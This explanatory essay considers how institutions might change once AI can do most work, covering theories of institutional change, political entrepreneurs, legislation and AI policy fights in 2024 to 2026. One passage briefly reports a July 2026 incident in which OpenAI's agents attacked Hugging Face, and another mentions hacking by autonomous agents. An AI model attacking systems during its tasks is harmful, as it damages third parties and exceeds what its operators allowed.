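# How societies could change themselves after transformative AI: political entrepreneurs, founders, legislation and culture

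## The question: what shapes society once AI can do most work

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do most of the work that people now do for a living. Much of the writing on that prospect is about whether AI systems would be safe and whose orders they would follow. How society would change, and who would change it, is a separate question that no single established theory answers. Political science, economics and sociology each offer part of an answer, but nearly all of their evidence comes from societies in which most people had to work.

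Suppose AI has made a country four times richer within fifteen years. Farms, hospitals and offices run with a handful of staff, and the systems that run them follow their operators' instructions. Nobody has yet decided who receives the new income, who may own the systems, or what people will do all day. Better engineering would not settle these questions. The same machines could support a country where every citizen draws a dividend from a public fund, or one where forty families own the data centres and everyone else lives on an allowance those families can cut. Some questions would never reach a parliament, such as whether people see an adult without a job as a failure or as normal.

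### What the terms mean

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, a definition that goes back to Holden Karnofsky in 2016. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found this definition and three rivals ambiguous because a reader cannot tell what "comparable" would look like. They distinguish several claims that people often confuse. AI might permanently change a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. It might spread through every industry, as electricity did. Or it might remake the conditions of life, as farming and mechanised manufacturing did. In each case they look for "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo, whatever its knowledge and resources. Their long-run data on world output and war-making capacity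 show only one sharp bend, at the industrial revolution, which is very little history from which to forecast another.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower term for AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone dislike the term, partly because it directs attention to humanlike minds instead of what matters, AI's effects on society, which could be enormous even if AI doesn't match people at everything.

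The opening case requires labour-replacing AI, meaning AI, with robots where needed, that does most paid tasks better or more cheaply than people, so that most human labour loses its market value. AGI would not bring this about automatically. An accountant would keep her job if a system did her work perfectly but cost more per hour than she does, and a roofer would keep his until someone built a robot that could work on roofs. Price already matters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the cost of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, is not justified for many tasks.

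One measure of how close AI is to doing most work is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects and has human judges count how many results match a paid professional's. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3% of the projects on 10 November 2026, up from 2.5% for the best model of October 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents at the company completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. AI still lags on work that requires judgement. When the testing organisation METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

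The 41% of projects represents far less than 41% of employment, because the index leaves out manual work, conversations with the client and jobs that run for months. Its projects span 23 freelance trades and more than 6,000 hours of professional work, all done at a computer (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Agents are also less reliable on longer tasks. Ramez Naam, a sceptic about fast forecasts, calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed four times in five only on tasks of about nine minutes for Google's and sixteen for OpenAI's, though he adjusted the OpenAI figure himself. This is compatible with OpenAI's 46%, because an agent can finish nearly half of the long tasks and still need a person to check which ones it completed.

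The lag in judgement is more directly relevant to the opening case. Models learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. No computer can check whether a law on the ownership of AI was wise, and its results may take decades to show. METR's tests covered AI research, not politics, so they only loosely suggest that people would have less reason to trust an AI's answer about ownership than its answer about a bridge.

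An institution is a lasting rule or practice, formal or informal, that shapes how people deal with one another. Inheritance law is an institution, and so is the habit of asking a stranger what he does for a living. A trajectory is the long-run course of a society, such as the two centuries of growth that followed the steam engine, rather than a single event or policy, such as a tax cut.

Lock-in is a state in which a feature of society becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the word mainly of technologies, and their mildest example is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and still dominant. They add that lock-in implies nothing about whether the path was a good one. In the opening case the danger would be social. If the first settlement on ownership hands the owners enough power to block every later settlement, a rule that officials drafted in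 a busy spring could outlive everyone affected by it. (The philosopher William MacAskill has a word, viatopia, for a society that has avoided fixing its final goal but is well placed to find and reach a good one.)

### Change from inside and from outside

A drought is exogenous to a farming village because its causes lie outside the village. The irrigation rules the villagers then adopt are endogenous because they result from the villagers' own interests and quarrels.

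Such rules can be hard to get even when every farmer would gain from them. Suppose a day spent cleaning the water channel costs a farmer 10 coins in lost work and brings extra water worth 2 coins to each of 20 farms. If all 20 farmers clean, each receives water worth 40 coins and comes out 30 coins ahead. A farmer who stays at home while the other 19 clean comes out 38 coins ahead. If every farmer stays at home for this reason, the channel silts up. This is a collective action problem, in which all members of a group would gain from acting together, but each does better by leaving the effort to others. A fine for absentees would solve it, but someone has to spend evenings persuading the village to adopt the fine, and each farmer would again do better by leaving that work to others.

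Whether a change counts as external depends on the country. For a small country that rents its models from abroad, the arrival of labour-replacing AI would be an outside shock, much like the drought. In the countries that build the systems, it is partly internal, since laws, investors, customers and public opinion all affect the pace.

Customers help pay for the next model, and they have been moving towards the strongest ones. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that from 20 April to 22 November 2026, weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. Public alarm and company policy can push effort in other directions. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and it grew faster after the company responded to the July incident in which its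 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The causes of the recent speed-up are disputed. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, which makes Claude, and estimated that its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. It attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI itself, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Money buys more than training compute, so both findings may be partly right. On either account, the speed-up resulted from companies' decisions to spend more or to put their own models to work.

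Slowing AI development is the channel-cleaning problem on a larger scale, because a laboratory might well prefer a slower race and still gain by going fast while the others slow down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him; Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump did not. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, but expects later dates if laboratories or governments act together to limit the pace. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. They warn that a public which does not shape the agenda now may miss its chance. The opening case is therefore a simplification, since it begins with AI already in place. A country that reached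 that point would have been making choices about AI for years, and some of the people with most to gain from the settlement would have gained their position during that time.

### Obedience, control and response

Arguments about AI and the future often merge three questions. The first is technical: whether AI systems do what their operators tell them. The opening case assumes a good answer, which nobody has yet. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's November 2026 model GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi judged that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one critic's view of one product, but that year's hacking incidents involving autonomous agents are harder to dismiss as a matter of opinion.

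A perfectly obedient AI system would serve an elected cabinet, a company board or one officer with the right passwords equally well. Solving the technical problem of making AI obey therefore leaves open who will have the power to give it orders.

The remaining question, and the subject here, is how the society around the systems responds. Good answers to the other two questions do not settle it. Even if the systems obey and an elected government commands them, citizens might lawfully sell their shares in the public fund until a few buyers own most of it, or go on despising anyone without a job long after the jobs have gone. How much society's response matters does depend on who commands the systems, though. If one person commanded them all and needed nobody's cooperation, everyone else's response would count for little. It matters most where several parties share control, or where those in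 control still have to take other people into account.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University gives a reason to expect the response to matter a good deal. It describes AI as a social technology, a systematic way of reorganising relations among people, like markets, bureaucracy and democracy. All of these depend on what the essay calls coarse-graining, which means compressing a complicated reality into a summary that people can act on. A price summarises what it takes to produce a thing, a census category summarises a household, and a language model summarises an enormous body of text. Each summary leaves things out. On this view, the effects of AI depend on how its summaries fit with those that institutions already use.

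Suppose the country in the opening case pays its dividend through an office where a model reads the applications. According to the essay, training a model for good average performance makes it worse at rare cases and at groups that appear little in its data. A widow with an unusual family history might therefore lose her payment. With the same model, she would get it back only if the law let her appeal to a human official.

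The essay does not support the premise that AI will do most work. It scorns talk of AGI and denies that large models are on their way to becoming agents. Its argument also fits a gradual arrival of AI better than a sudden one, because systems that ran a whole office would leave less of the old institution to fit into. The argument seems right for the years in which people and models work together in offices.

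### Four channels

People inside a society can change its institutions through at least four channels. The evidence that these channels work comes from past and present societies, where governments and employers that ignored people risked losing their labour. Applying that evidence to a country that no longer needs people's labour is an extrapolation, and some channels may remain more effective there than others.

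Political entrepreneurs invest effort, reputation or money in building a coalition for a political change, in the hope of some return. One might unite former clerks and small shopkeepers behind a national dividend. Founders start new organisations, usually companies, and set their first purpose and rules. A founder might open workshops where a few thousand people with nothing to do on weekdays can spend the day. Legislation turns a bargain into rules that also bind those who opposed it, such as a limit on how much computing capacity one family may own. Culture changes what people regard as acceptable, sometimes because a norm entrepreneur (a person who works to bring about such a change) has accepted being thought odd for a while.

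Individuals act through all four, often at the same time. A retired teacher in that country could canvass for the dividend, invest her savings in the workshops, testify on the ownership bill and stop asking new acquaintances what they do for a living.

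## How institutions change from within

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) calls institutions persistent "almost by definition" but adds that they do sometimes change. Change that comes from within a society is hard to explain. A rule lasts because the people who live under it have reasons to follow it, and those reasons leave them little motive to break it. Political scientists and economists have proposed at least three explanations, though applying any of them to labour-replacing AI is an extrapolation.

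### Rules that wear away their own support

*A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the paper, an institution is self-enforcing when each person does best by following it, given how everyone else behaves. For example, drivers keep to the right because oncoming drivers do. If this were all that determined whether institutions last, only an outside shock could change them.

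Greif and Laitin add that following a rule for decades changes people's wealth, loyalties and skills, which help determine whether the rule is still worth following. They call these conditions quasi-parameters because people treat them as fixed from day to day, like the parameters of a game, although the institution slowly changes them. An institution reinforces itself if these side effects make it worth following in a wider range of circumstances, and undermines itself if they narrow that range.

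Two merchants who trade with each other every year can illustrate the kind of model Greif and Laitin use (the numbers are invented). Honest dealing earns each of them 4 a year. Either could cheat once for an extra 4, but the other would never trade with him again. Each values next year's income at 70% of the same income now, so a future of honest dealing is worth 4 / (1 − 0.7), or about 13.3, against 8 from cheating today, and they stay honest. But with every deal each merchant learns a little of the other's business, and the yearly gain from trading falls to 3, then 2, then 1. At 2, honesty is still worth 6.7 against 6 from cheating. At 1 it is worth 3.3 against 5, and one of them cheats. In general, honesty is the better choice while the weight on next year's income is at least e / (b + e), where b is the yearly gain from trading and e is the extra from cheating. That threshold rose from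 0.5 to 0.8 as the gain fell, but an observer would have seen three years of honest trade and then a sudden betrayal.

The merchants stay honest this long only because they do not see the decline coming. If both knew the whole schedule, each would plan to cheat just before the end, then a year earlier to act before the other did, and so on back to the first deal. Greif and Laitin think people rarely know that much. People cannot observe most of what drives others' choices, and they have little attention to spare for rules that seem to work. Even someone who notices that conditions have shifted cannot count on others to change their behavior too. So people keep to the old rule through many small changes in the conditions that support it.

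Their main historical case is medieval Genoa, whose residents formed a self-governing commune around 1096. Two main clans shared power through elected consuls. Each expected the other to seize the city if it could, and each held back because the other was armed. Peace brought trade, which made the city a richer prize, so the clans fortified their quarters, recruited clients and taught their members to avenge insults. From 1154 the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, threatened northern Italy, and the danger held the clans together while Genoa grew richer still. Civil wars in Germany drew him away in 1164, and Genoa fell into a long civil war. The clans had kept the peace before 1154 without a threat from the emperor, but now they had more to fight over.

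In 1194 a later emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pressed the clans to accept a podestà, an outsider whom the city hired for one year to govern it with his own soldiers and judges. The city paid him at the end of his term. A clan that seized power would have had no reason to pay him, so he had good reason to oppose any clan that tried. This worked for a time, but the clans still had the same motive to arm. Families merged under common surnames into larger blocs, about thirty of which dominated the city by the fifteenth century, and eventually no podestà could keep them in balance.

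Venice's rules gave its clans less to fight for by sharing offices and trading profits among all the important families. To choose a doge, the head of the republic, Venetians drew thirty names by lot from the Great Council and then held nine more rounds of delegation and lottery, with no more than one member of a family on any committee. Clans gained little by arming, and they mattered less over the generations. Greif and Laitin acknowledge that Venice probably also started with wealth and force spread more evenly among its clans, and that it had a run of able leaders. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the rules.

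An institution can strengthen its own political support even as it becomes a worse deal for its members. Greif and Laitin's example is the state pension. Pensioners with a secure income live longer, and people who expect a pension have fewer children because they rely less on them for support in old age. Fewer workers then pay for more pensioners, so the return on contributions falls. Political support for the pension still rises, because a larger share of voters are old. A national AI dividend might also create voters who support it, whether or not it remained affordable.

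The theory implies that institutions built around work could look healthy until shortly before they fail. Suppose an accountancy firm takes on trainees because it will need experienced staff in ten years, and their routine work covers the cost of teaching them. The firm records that work and trains a model on it. Each year the model does more of the routine work, and the trainees cover a little less of their cost. The firm keeps hiring, partly because its rivals do. In one bad quarter it stops, its rivals stop too, and everyone blames the bad quarter, although the trainees had been covering less of their cost for years.

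This kind of story is much easier to tell after an institution has changed. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen object that Greif and Laitin give no way to know beforehand which conditions an institution will change. Greif and Laitin themselves say that the line between a parameter and a quasi-parameter is not rigid and is based on observation.

### Power, and promises nobody believes

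The Genoese clans were roughly equal in power. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) covers the more common case, in which one group is stronger. People want different institutions because institutions affect who gets what, and the stronger group usually gets the ones it wants.

A group's political strength can have two sources. Legal power, which Acemoglu and colleagues call de jure power, comes from the constitution and the electoral rules. De facto power is the ability to get one's way through wealth, force, organisation or strikes, regardless of the law. In Chile in 1973, Salvador Allende had the legal power of an elected president, but the army under General Pinochet overthrew him by force.

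Power and wealth shape each other in a cycle. The constitution gives some people legal power, and wealth gives some people de facto power. Together, these two kinds of power determine economic institutions, such as property law and the rules on hiring. Those institutions affect how much the economy produces and who gets it, and therefore who will have wealth and de facto power in the next round. The people who hold power now also decide the next constitution. This cycle tends to keep the same people rich and powerful, but Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to break when a shock, such as a new technology or trade route, enriches others.

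After 1500, Atlantic trade had opposite effects on the English and Spanish monarchies because the two countries differed in who was allowed to take part. English merchants could enter overseas trade fairly freely, grew rich on it and helped to pay for the armies that beat the king in the Civil War. In Spain the crown controlled colonial trade through a single body in Seville, and the profits strengthened it. By analogy, AI's effect on a country's politics would depend heavily on who could own and run the systems when they arrived.

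The Black Death is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a shock changes who is needed for production, although it made labour scarcer and AI would do the opposite. It killed about 40% of Europe's population in the 1340s, which made the surviving peasants more valuable. In most of western Europe they bargained their way out of serfdom, but in much of eastern Europe the lords succeeded in tying them to the land. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the historian Robert Brenner, who attributed the difference partly to how well villages had organised themselves against their lords, though parts of his account remain controversial. Since scarcity did not guarantee workers a better bargain, AI need not leave them with a worse one, but they would need some source of power other than scarcity.

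Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a commitment problem keeps the two sides from avoiding the struggle. In principle, they could adopt whatever institutions produce the most and divide the gains so that nobody loses, but a group with power cannot make a binding promise not to use it later. Their example is the Luddites, skilled English weavers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. The factory owners could have promised to keep paying the weavers well, but once the looms were running, the owners would have had every reason to dismiss them and hire cheaper workers. If the owners had paid in advance, the weavers could have taken the money and broken the looms anyway.

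Governments face the same difficulty when they make promises to protesters. Suppose protesters can frighten a government in one year out of five, and the government promises them 10 every year (again the figures are invented). If it pays only in the years when it is frightened, the promise is worth an average of 2 a year. A right to vote that brings them 6 every year is worth three times as much. Protesters who understand this will not go home for a promise of money, so a government that wants them to leave has to give up some power.

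Acemoglu and colleagues think this is why British elites extended the vote. The Reform Act of 1832, passed after years of riots, raised the electorate from 492,700 to 806,000, about 14.5% of adult men. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve and not to overthrow". Further acts in 1867 and 1884 raised the share to about 60%. In the thirty years after 1870, taxes more than doubled as a share of national product, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% to 100%. The timing fits the theory, though industrial growth was also changing much else in those years. Rulers in other countries, including much of Latin America, used troops against similar demands. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that British elites had more to lose from repression because their wealth lay increasingly in factories and skills, which fighting destroys, and less in land.

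Their theory implies that a company's promise to share its profits once AI does all the work would be about as credible as the factory owners' promise to the weavers, because the company could break it once it no longer needed anyone's goodwill. People who expected this would ask for something harder to take back, such as shares or a legal say in how the systems are run, while they could still hurt the company by striking. Owners with growing de facto power would likewise have an incentive to rewrite the constitution in their own favour. Pinochet did that in 1980 because he could not count on always being able to stage a coup.

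People who stand to lose income from AI would not necessarily resist it. English landowners saw rents fall sharply after 1870 and did not try to block the change, because they still had enough political power to protect themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that groups fight hardest when they expect to lose political power. Workers might therefore accept losing their wages more readily if they expected to keep an effective vote.

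The evidence that institutions matter is stronger than the evidence for this account of how they change. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awarded the three economists its 2024 prize, regards their research on former colonies as evidence that institutions affect long-run prosperity, but notes that the size of the effect is hard to determine. Their cycle of power and wealth rests mainly on historical cases they chose, and they describe it as a largely verbal outline that still lacks a full formal model.

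### Change without a break

Mahoney and Thelen study institutional changes that, unlike revolutions and reform acts, are hard to date. An institution can end up doing the opposite of what it once did without anyone abolishing it. The British House of Lords began to take shape in the thirteenth century as a council of landowners. A Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative government added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour government removed most of the hereditary peers around the turn of the twenty-first century. By 2006 the House of Lords, once a chamber of aristocrats, had become a notable defender of civil liberties.

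Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four ways in which institutions change from within, including displacement, layering and conversion. In displacement, new rules replace old ones, sometimes gradually, as when market institutions in China competed with state-run ones and people increasingly switched to them. In layering, reformers keep the old rule and add another beside it. European conservatives, for example, could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private ones and hoped the balance would shift. In conversion, people keep the rule but use it for a new purpose. The YMCA, for example, started with a mainly religious mission, and later leaders turned it into a general community organisation.

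Drift, in which a rule stays the same while the world around it changes, requires the least effort. As Japanese voters moved to the cities, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party neglected to move parliamentary seats with them. Rural votes came to count for more, and the party benefited without having to change the rules.

A tax can drift too. Suppose a country has an output of 100, of which 60% goes to wages, and it funds pensions and health care with a 20% payroll tax. The tax raises 12. AI then doubles output to 200 while labour's share falls to 20%, so wages fall to 40 and the same tax raises 8. Its revenue has dropped from 12% of output to 4%, although nobody has voted to cut anything. To collect 12% of output from wages alone, parliament would have to raise the rate to 60%. The obvious alternative would be to tax the owners of the AI systems, since non-wage income has risen from 40 to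 160. But that would require a new law, and the owners could avoid the tax simply by blocking it.

According to Mahoney and Thelen, the most likely of the four types of change depends on how easily defenders of the old rule can block change and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing that rule.

| Kind of change | Can defenders block change? | Discretion in applying the rule | Invented case under labour-replacing AI |
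|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Hardly | Little | A public fund pays every citizen a dividend, and people leave wage-based insurance until it closes |
| Layering | Easily | Little | Pensioners protect the old pension, so parliament adds a small AI dividend on top |
| Drift | Easily | Wide | Claimants must still look for "suitable work" after most of it has gone |
| Conversion | Hardly | Wide | Job centres use an unchanged statute to pay people who care for relatives |

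The payroll tax does not fit this scheme well. It leaves officials almost no discretion, so Mahoney and Thelen would expect layering, but it drifts instead. The same could be said of Japan's parliamentary seats. Drift seems to need only a rule written in terms that can go out of date, such as wages, and enough people who benefit from leaving the rule unchanged.

Gradual change also does not necessarily favour people who lack power. The political scientist Giovanni Capoccia points out that institutions can give those in charge the means to channel, delay or prevent change. The owners in the payroll example might even support a small AI dividend if it reduced the pressure to change the tax system.

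### Crises and individuals

The three theories differ on how much change depends on a crisis. Acemoglu and colleagues give crises the largest role, because in most of their cases rulers share power only when someone threatens to take it. They allow that a ruling group may also change the rules when its own interests shift. Greif and Laitin think a crisis mostly reveals changes that have already happened. Genoa's civil war began when the emperor turned his attention elsewhere, but the clans had been arming for years. Mahoney and Thelen think scholars overrate crises because slow changes become visible only over long periods.

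The history of Britain's Parliament partly supports both sides. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that the unelected House of Lords kept diluting what new voters had won in the Commons. Mahoney and Thelen find that in the twentieth century, governments of three parties gradually cut the Lords back. Perhaps people without power need a threat to win a share of it, while people who already have a share can change an institution through ordinary politics. That would make the years before labour loses its value especially important. The payroll tax could fade without any crisis, but the people harmed could repair it through ordinary politics only if their votes still counted.

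The theories also differ in how much influence they give individuals. Peter Hall, another political scientist, finds that the rational-choice approach is better at explaining how institutions operate than how they change. Greif and Laitin take this approach, and in their account most people follow the rules they inherit. An individual matters mainly when the conditions behind a rule have changed and few people have noticed. Someone who understands the situation better, or is willing to take a risk, can then show the others that a different arrangement would work.

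Mahoney and Thelen give individuals a larger role in changing institutions, because no rule is precise enough to cover every case and somebody has to interpret it. In 1964 the US Congress set up a commission against job discrimination and deliberately made it weak. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, judges read the law broadly, and the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. They didn't need a majority in Congress, but they did need a statute vague enough to interpret broadly.

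Acemoglu and colleagues write mostly about groups, such as merchants, lords and the poor. In their theory, a group's de facto power depends partly on whether its members can overcome their collective action problem, and they admit they have no satisfactory theory of when groups manage this. Their model does not include the person who persuades a crowd to take to the streets or merchants to pay for an army.

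## Political entrepreneurs

A group that wants a new rule still needs someone to get its members to act together. Political entrepreneurs do this before anyone knows whether the coalition will stay together. Their reward may be high office, or only the satisfaction of seeing the law pass.

### What sets them apart

Robert Dahl described a political entrepreneur in *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of power in New Haven, Connecticut. Most residents had some political resource, such as a vote, spare time or useful friends, but made little use of it. Dahl called this unused capacity slack. Richard Lee, who became mayor in 1954 after losing two earlier elections, drew on this slack. He brought business leaders, union officials and people from Yale University onto a commission that backed his plan to rebuild the city centre, and each success made his next request easier. Dahl concluded that a leader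 this skilled is not simply the agent of his backers, because he assembled them himself. But the rebuilding also forced thousands of people out of their homes.

Mark Schneider and Paul Teske (1992), in *Toward a Theory of the Political Entrepreneur*, define political entrepreneurs as individuals who change the direction and flow of politics. Taken literally, this definition excludes everyone who tried and failed. Counting only those who succeeded would make political entrepreneurs look more powerful than they are, so it is safer to include failed attempts.

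Suppose a country is arguing over a national dividend from AI income. An ordinary politician finds out which side her voters are on and joins it. A lobbyist argues for what his client already wants, and is usually paid even if the bill fails. An activist marches for the dividend and may never speak to anyone who doubts it. A political entrepreneur notices that shopkeepers are losing customers because clerks have lost their wages, persuades both groups that they need the same law, and risks her career to get it passed. These labels describe activities better than they describe people, since one person may do all four in a single year.

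### From grievance to majority

Political entrepreneurs start with a grievance that nobody has yet turned into a demand. A clerk who loses her job to an AI system may blame her manager, or herself. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford (1988) studied how movements frame such grievances by offering a diagnosis and a remedy. Several frames would fit the clerk's case. If the company trained the system on her records, perhaps it owes her a share of the profits. If a foreign firm built the system, she may want a tariff, and if she thinks she lacks the right skills, she may want training. An entrepreneur who reaches her early has some influence over which of these frames she accepts.

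People who agree on a frame still need money to campaign. Suppose 100,000 former clerks would each gain 500 a year from the dividend, and the campaign for it costs 500,000, or 5 each. Like the farmers with the silted channel, each clerk does better by leaving the others to pay. Robert Salisbury (1969), in *An Exchange Theory of Interest Groups*, compared the organiser who solves this problem to a business owner selling a product. She might offer legal advice worth 15 to each member, provide it in bulk for 7 and charge 12. The clerks join for the advice, and the remaining 5 from each pays for the campaign. The organiser has to hire the lawyers before the first member signs up, and she loses her money if too few do. AI might make the advice much cheaper to provide, but clerks could then get it without joining.

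A new coalition is often a minority at first and has to take votes from the other side. William Riker, in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), showed that it can do this without changing anyone's mind, by raising a second issue on which its opponents disagree. One of his cases is a 1956 bill in the US House of Representatives to give states federal money to build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. Many northern Democrats supported it, and so did many Republicans who disliked the whole bill. Southern Democrats would not vote for the amended bill, and it failed. Riker argues that some of the Republicans backed the amendment to kill the bill.

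The same manoeuvre can help to pass a law. In a parliament of 100, for example, 44 members might favour the dividend and 56 oppose it, with the opponents made up of 31 members close to business and 25 from rural districts. The entrepreneur adds a clause that lets local councils refuse a data centre. If 10 rural members want the clause more than they dislike the dividend, and none of the original 44 objects to the clause, the bill passes with 54 votes even though nobody has changed their opinion of the dividend.

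Even a majority may have to wait for an opportunity to act. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews about health and transport policy with people in and around the US federal government. Kingdon found that problems, proposals and political moods mostly develop separately. Experts may work on a proposal for years while politicians attend to something else. Then a crash or an election opens what he called a policy window, a short period in which the government is ready to act, and an entrepreneur who already has a proposal presents it as the answer. By his own rating, entrepreneurs were important in 15 of his 23 case studies. The study covers only two policy fields in one country in the 1970s, but it suggests that much of the work on a proposal happens before politicians pay attention to it.

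### Who pays and who benefits

Some laws need an entrepreneur more than others. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or are spread thinly over many. The category names in the table are Wilson's, and the AI examples are invented.

| | Costs spread over many | Costs fall on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits spread over many** | Majoritarian politics: a dividend for everyone, paid from a general sales tax | Entrepreneurial politics: safety tests that AI companies must pay for |
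| **Benefits go to a few** | Client politics: a tax break for data centres | Interest-group politics: a rule that AI companies must pay news publishers |

Suppose the safety tests are worth 2 a year to each of 10 million people and cost three companies 4 million each. The country gains 20 million and loses 12 million, so the rule is worth having. But no citizen will spend an evening writing to parliament to gain 2, while each company would spend almost 4 million to stop the rule, so the companies win if no one intervenes.

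Laws of this kind do sometimes pass, and Wilson thought they usually needed someone who could use a scandal or crisis to rouse an unorganised public. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published a book accusing American carmakers of selling dangerous cars. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and the head of the company apologised publicly after a Senate committee found out. Congress passed a car safety law in 1966. Nader had no large organisation behind him at the time, and General Motors' mistake in investigating him brought him much of his audience.

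An issue's place in Wilson's table can change. The risks of a powerful AI model are spread over everyone, but the noise and power demand of a data centre fall partly on one town, whose residents can meet in person. That may be why people have organised more easily against data centres than in support of safety rules.

People can also find it easier to block AI when the losses fall on a small group. Anton Leicht, in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, gives the example of American dockworkers, whose union defeated a push to automate the ports although almost everyone else would have gained. He expects many more groups like them, with richer members spread over more of the country. The comparison is weaker for labour-replacing AI. Dockworkers can organise because there are only a few thousand of them and they can stop a port by walking out. If most workers lose their market value together,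 the losses are spread over a huge group whose walkouts would no longer stop any work.

### Does the individual matter?

Perhaps someone else would have written Nader's book. Historical cases cannot settle this, because a capable person may rise when conditions already favour change. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem for national leaders by studying those who had died in office of illness or in an accident since the Second World War. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They left assassinations out of the main test because political or economic trouble might cause both a murder and a change in economic growth.

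Jones and Olken had enough data on 57 of these deaths to compare economic growth in the years before and after. A successor may be better or worse than the dead leader, so the average change could be zero even if leaders matter a great deal. They therefore tested whether growth changed more, in either direction, after these deaths than at other times, and it did. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, which would leave a country about 16% richer after ten years. They found the effect in autocracies but could not detect one in democracies, where parliaments, courts and parties constrain the leader.

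This is strong evidence that individuals can matter, but only indirect evidence about political entrepreneurs, because Jones and Olken studied people who already held the highest office and measured economic growth instead of institutions. Extending their result to the future adds uncertainty. If AI let a ruler govern without the cooperation of officials and soldiers, it would remove some of the constraints that seem to make individual leaders less important in democracies.

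Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt, in *Political Entrepreneurs* (2020), study people who start further from power. They compare the established parties of western Europe to firms that dominate a market. A challenger party, which they define as one that has not held government office, has little chance on the familiar questions of tax and welfare. It does better with an issue that the large parties avoid because it would divide their own voters, as green parties did with the environment and radical-right parties with immigration and the European Union. It also attacks the established parties as a group. The large parties can respond by avoiding the issue or by taking a similar position, and most challengers stay small. But a challenger can change what other parties talk about without winning an election. AI could become an issue for challengers to take up, since it divides the large parties'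 voters between those who welcome cheaper services and those who fear for their jobs.

### Two legislators

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, got a bill on the safety of advanced AI through the legislature in 2024. Much of the industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report recommended that AI companies disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener wrote a narrower bill along those lines. Anthropic endorsed it, so the industry was no longer united, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

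Kingdon's and Riker's ideas both fit this case. Wiener had a proposal ready when the experts' report made disclosure respectable, and his opponents were divided. He also made large concessions, and the new law required much less of the companies than the old bill would have. Nobody can tell from one case how much of his success came from persistence and how much from the concessions.

In November 2026 Wiener won the San Francisco seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. He beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor backed by unions and endorsed by Pelosi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). The result should not be read as a vote on AI. Wiener was already well known for his work on housing, and in KALW's *Scott Weiner and Connie Chan respond as results come in* (2026), a reporter at his election party said he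 had called affordability his top priority all along.

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on advanced AI, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress and lost on 23 June 2026 to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. Super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with a candidate, spent $27 million on the race (Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*). Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation of AI, spent $8 million against Bores.

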